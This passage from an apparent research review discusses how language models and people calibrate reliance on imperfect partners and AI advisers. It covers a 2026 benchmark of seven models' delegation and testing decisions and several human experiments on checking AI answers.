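People may misjudge how far to rely on an answer because they are tired, in a hurry or impressed by good prose. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models, to which none of these reasons applies, in 324 scenarios where each model had to decide how far to rely on imperfect partners. Each scenario involved three decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a test of a partner's work or take over. The instructions gave the rules for how partners performed and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

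OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97 per cent of the scenarios, compared with between 57 and 82 per cent for the other six models. Their most common error in one group of scenarios was testing too much. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these, a test cost 0.30 and would have reduced the expected losses by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

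Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories and compared its choices. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86 per cent of pairs. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded performance after the partner failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. This is the same kind of error as that of the clerk whose estimates rise and fall with an assistant's accuracy but are always too high.

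Telling the models exactly how likely each partner was to do well did not fully solve the problem. With these probabilities, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight earlier errors but made five new ones.

The difficulty is therefore not unique to people, at least when it comes to turning evidence about a partner into a good decision. Sol's results show that this problem can be solved almost completely when the rules and costs are known. But no people attempted the same scenarios, so Chu and Huang's results can't show whether the models did better or worse than people would have. The models also did not have to judge whether a well-written answer was true, which people found hard in the experiments by Steyvers, Jones and Kim, where they tended to check too little.

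### Which standards the experiments can test

Jones and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of the calibration view. If trust has to follow capability, the students without feedback failed, because they relied on the always-wrong adviser as much as on the always-right one. This resembles the replacement test, except that different people received different advisers instead of the same people having theirs replaced. But the experiments recorded what people did, and someone who switched answers on a hard question may simply have thought the adviser's guess was no worse than her own.

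Steyvers and colleagues' ratings bear on Ferrario's form of reliabilism, which concerns whether people's way of assessing a system is reliable. Judging answers by their accompanying explanations was barely reliable for people without expertise. The experiments provide little evidence about the simpler form, which concerns whether the source is reliable. Kim and colleagues set Theta's accuracy at 50 per cent, and Jones and colleagues instructed their adviser to argue for false answers. These choices are useful for studying people, but they do not show how often an assistant errs in ordinary use or how easily a right answer could have been wrong.

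Whether someone should check an answer depends partly on what would happen if it were wrong. This makes the decision-based view harder to test than it seems, even though researchers know which answers were right. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same, and people who opened links took about twice as long over a question. Zhou and colleagues told their players that the points would not affect their pay. For someone in that position, leaving a link unopened may be reasonable. A clerk whose mistake could lose a client's case has much more reason to open it, but these experiments don't show whether she would.

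Internalists would want to know why people accepted an answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants at the end to explain their decisions, and 45 wrote that they had overruled Theta when it conflicted with the sources. Another 29 said they had overruled it when it gave no sources, a much weaker reason because an answer without links can still be right. Comments like these explain some rejections. Recordings of what people open, read and copy, like those in the experiment with planted misinformation, could help to separate the informed and misinformed deference that Karnatak and colleagues describe.

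The tasks were also short, and the models are no longer new. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and their model, GPT-4.5, has since been withdrawn. Kim and colleagues generated Theta's answers in 2024, and Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so users have fewer errors to accept but also fewer chances to learn where errors occur. None of the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed took place in the field, and only two concerned medicine.

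Nearly all this research depends on questions with known answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that people also treat chatbots as authorities on personal questions that have no verifiable answer, and describes an experiment with 520 people on how their perceptions of AI affect this behavior. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, researchers can record how readily she takes the advice, but they can't calculate d′ because they can't score the advice as right or wrong.
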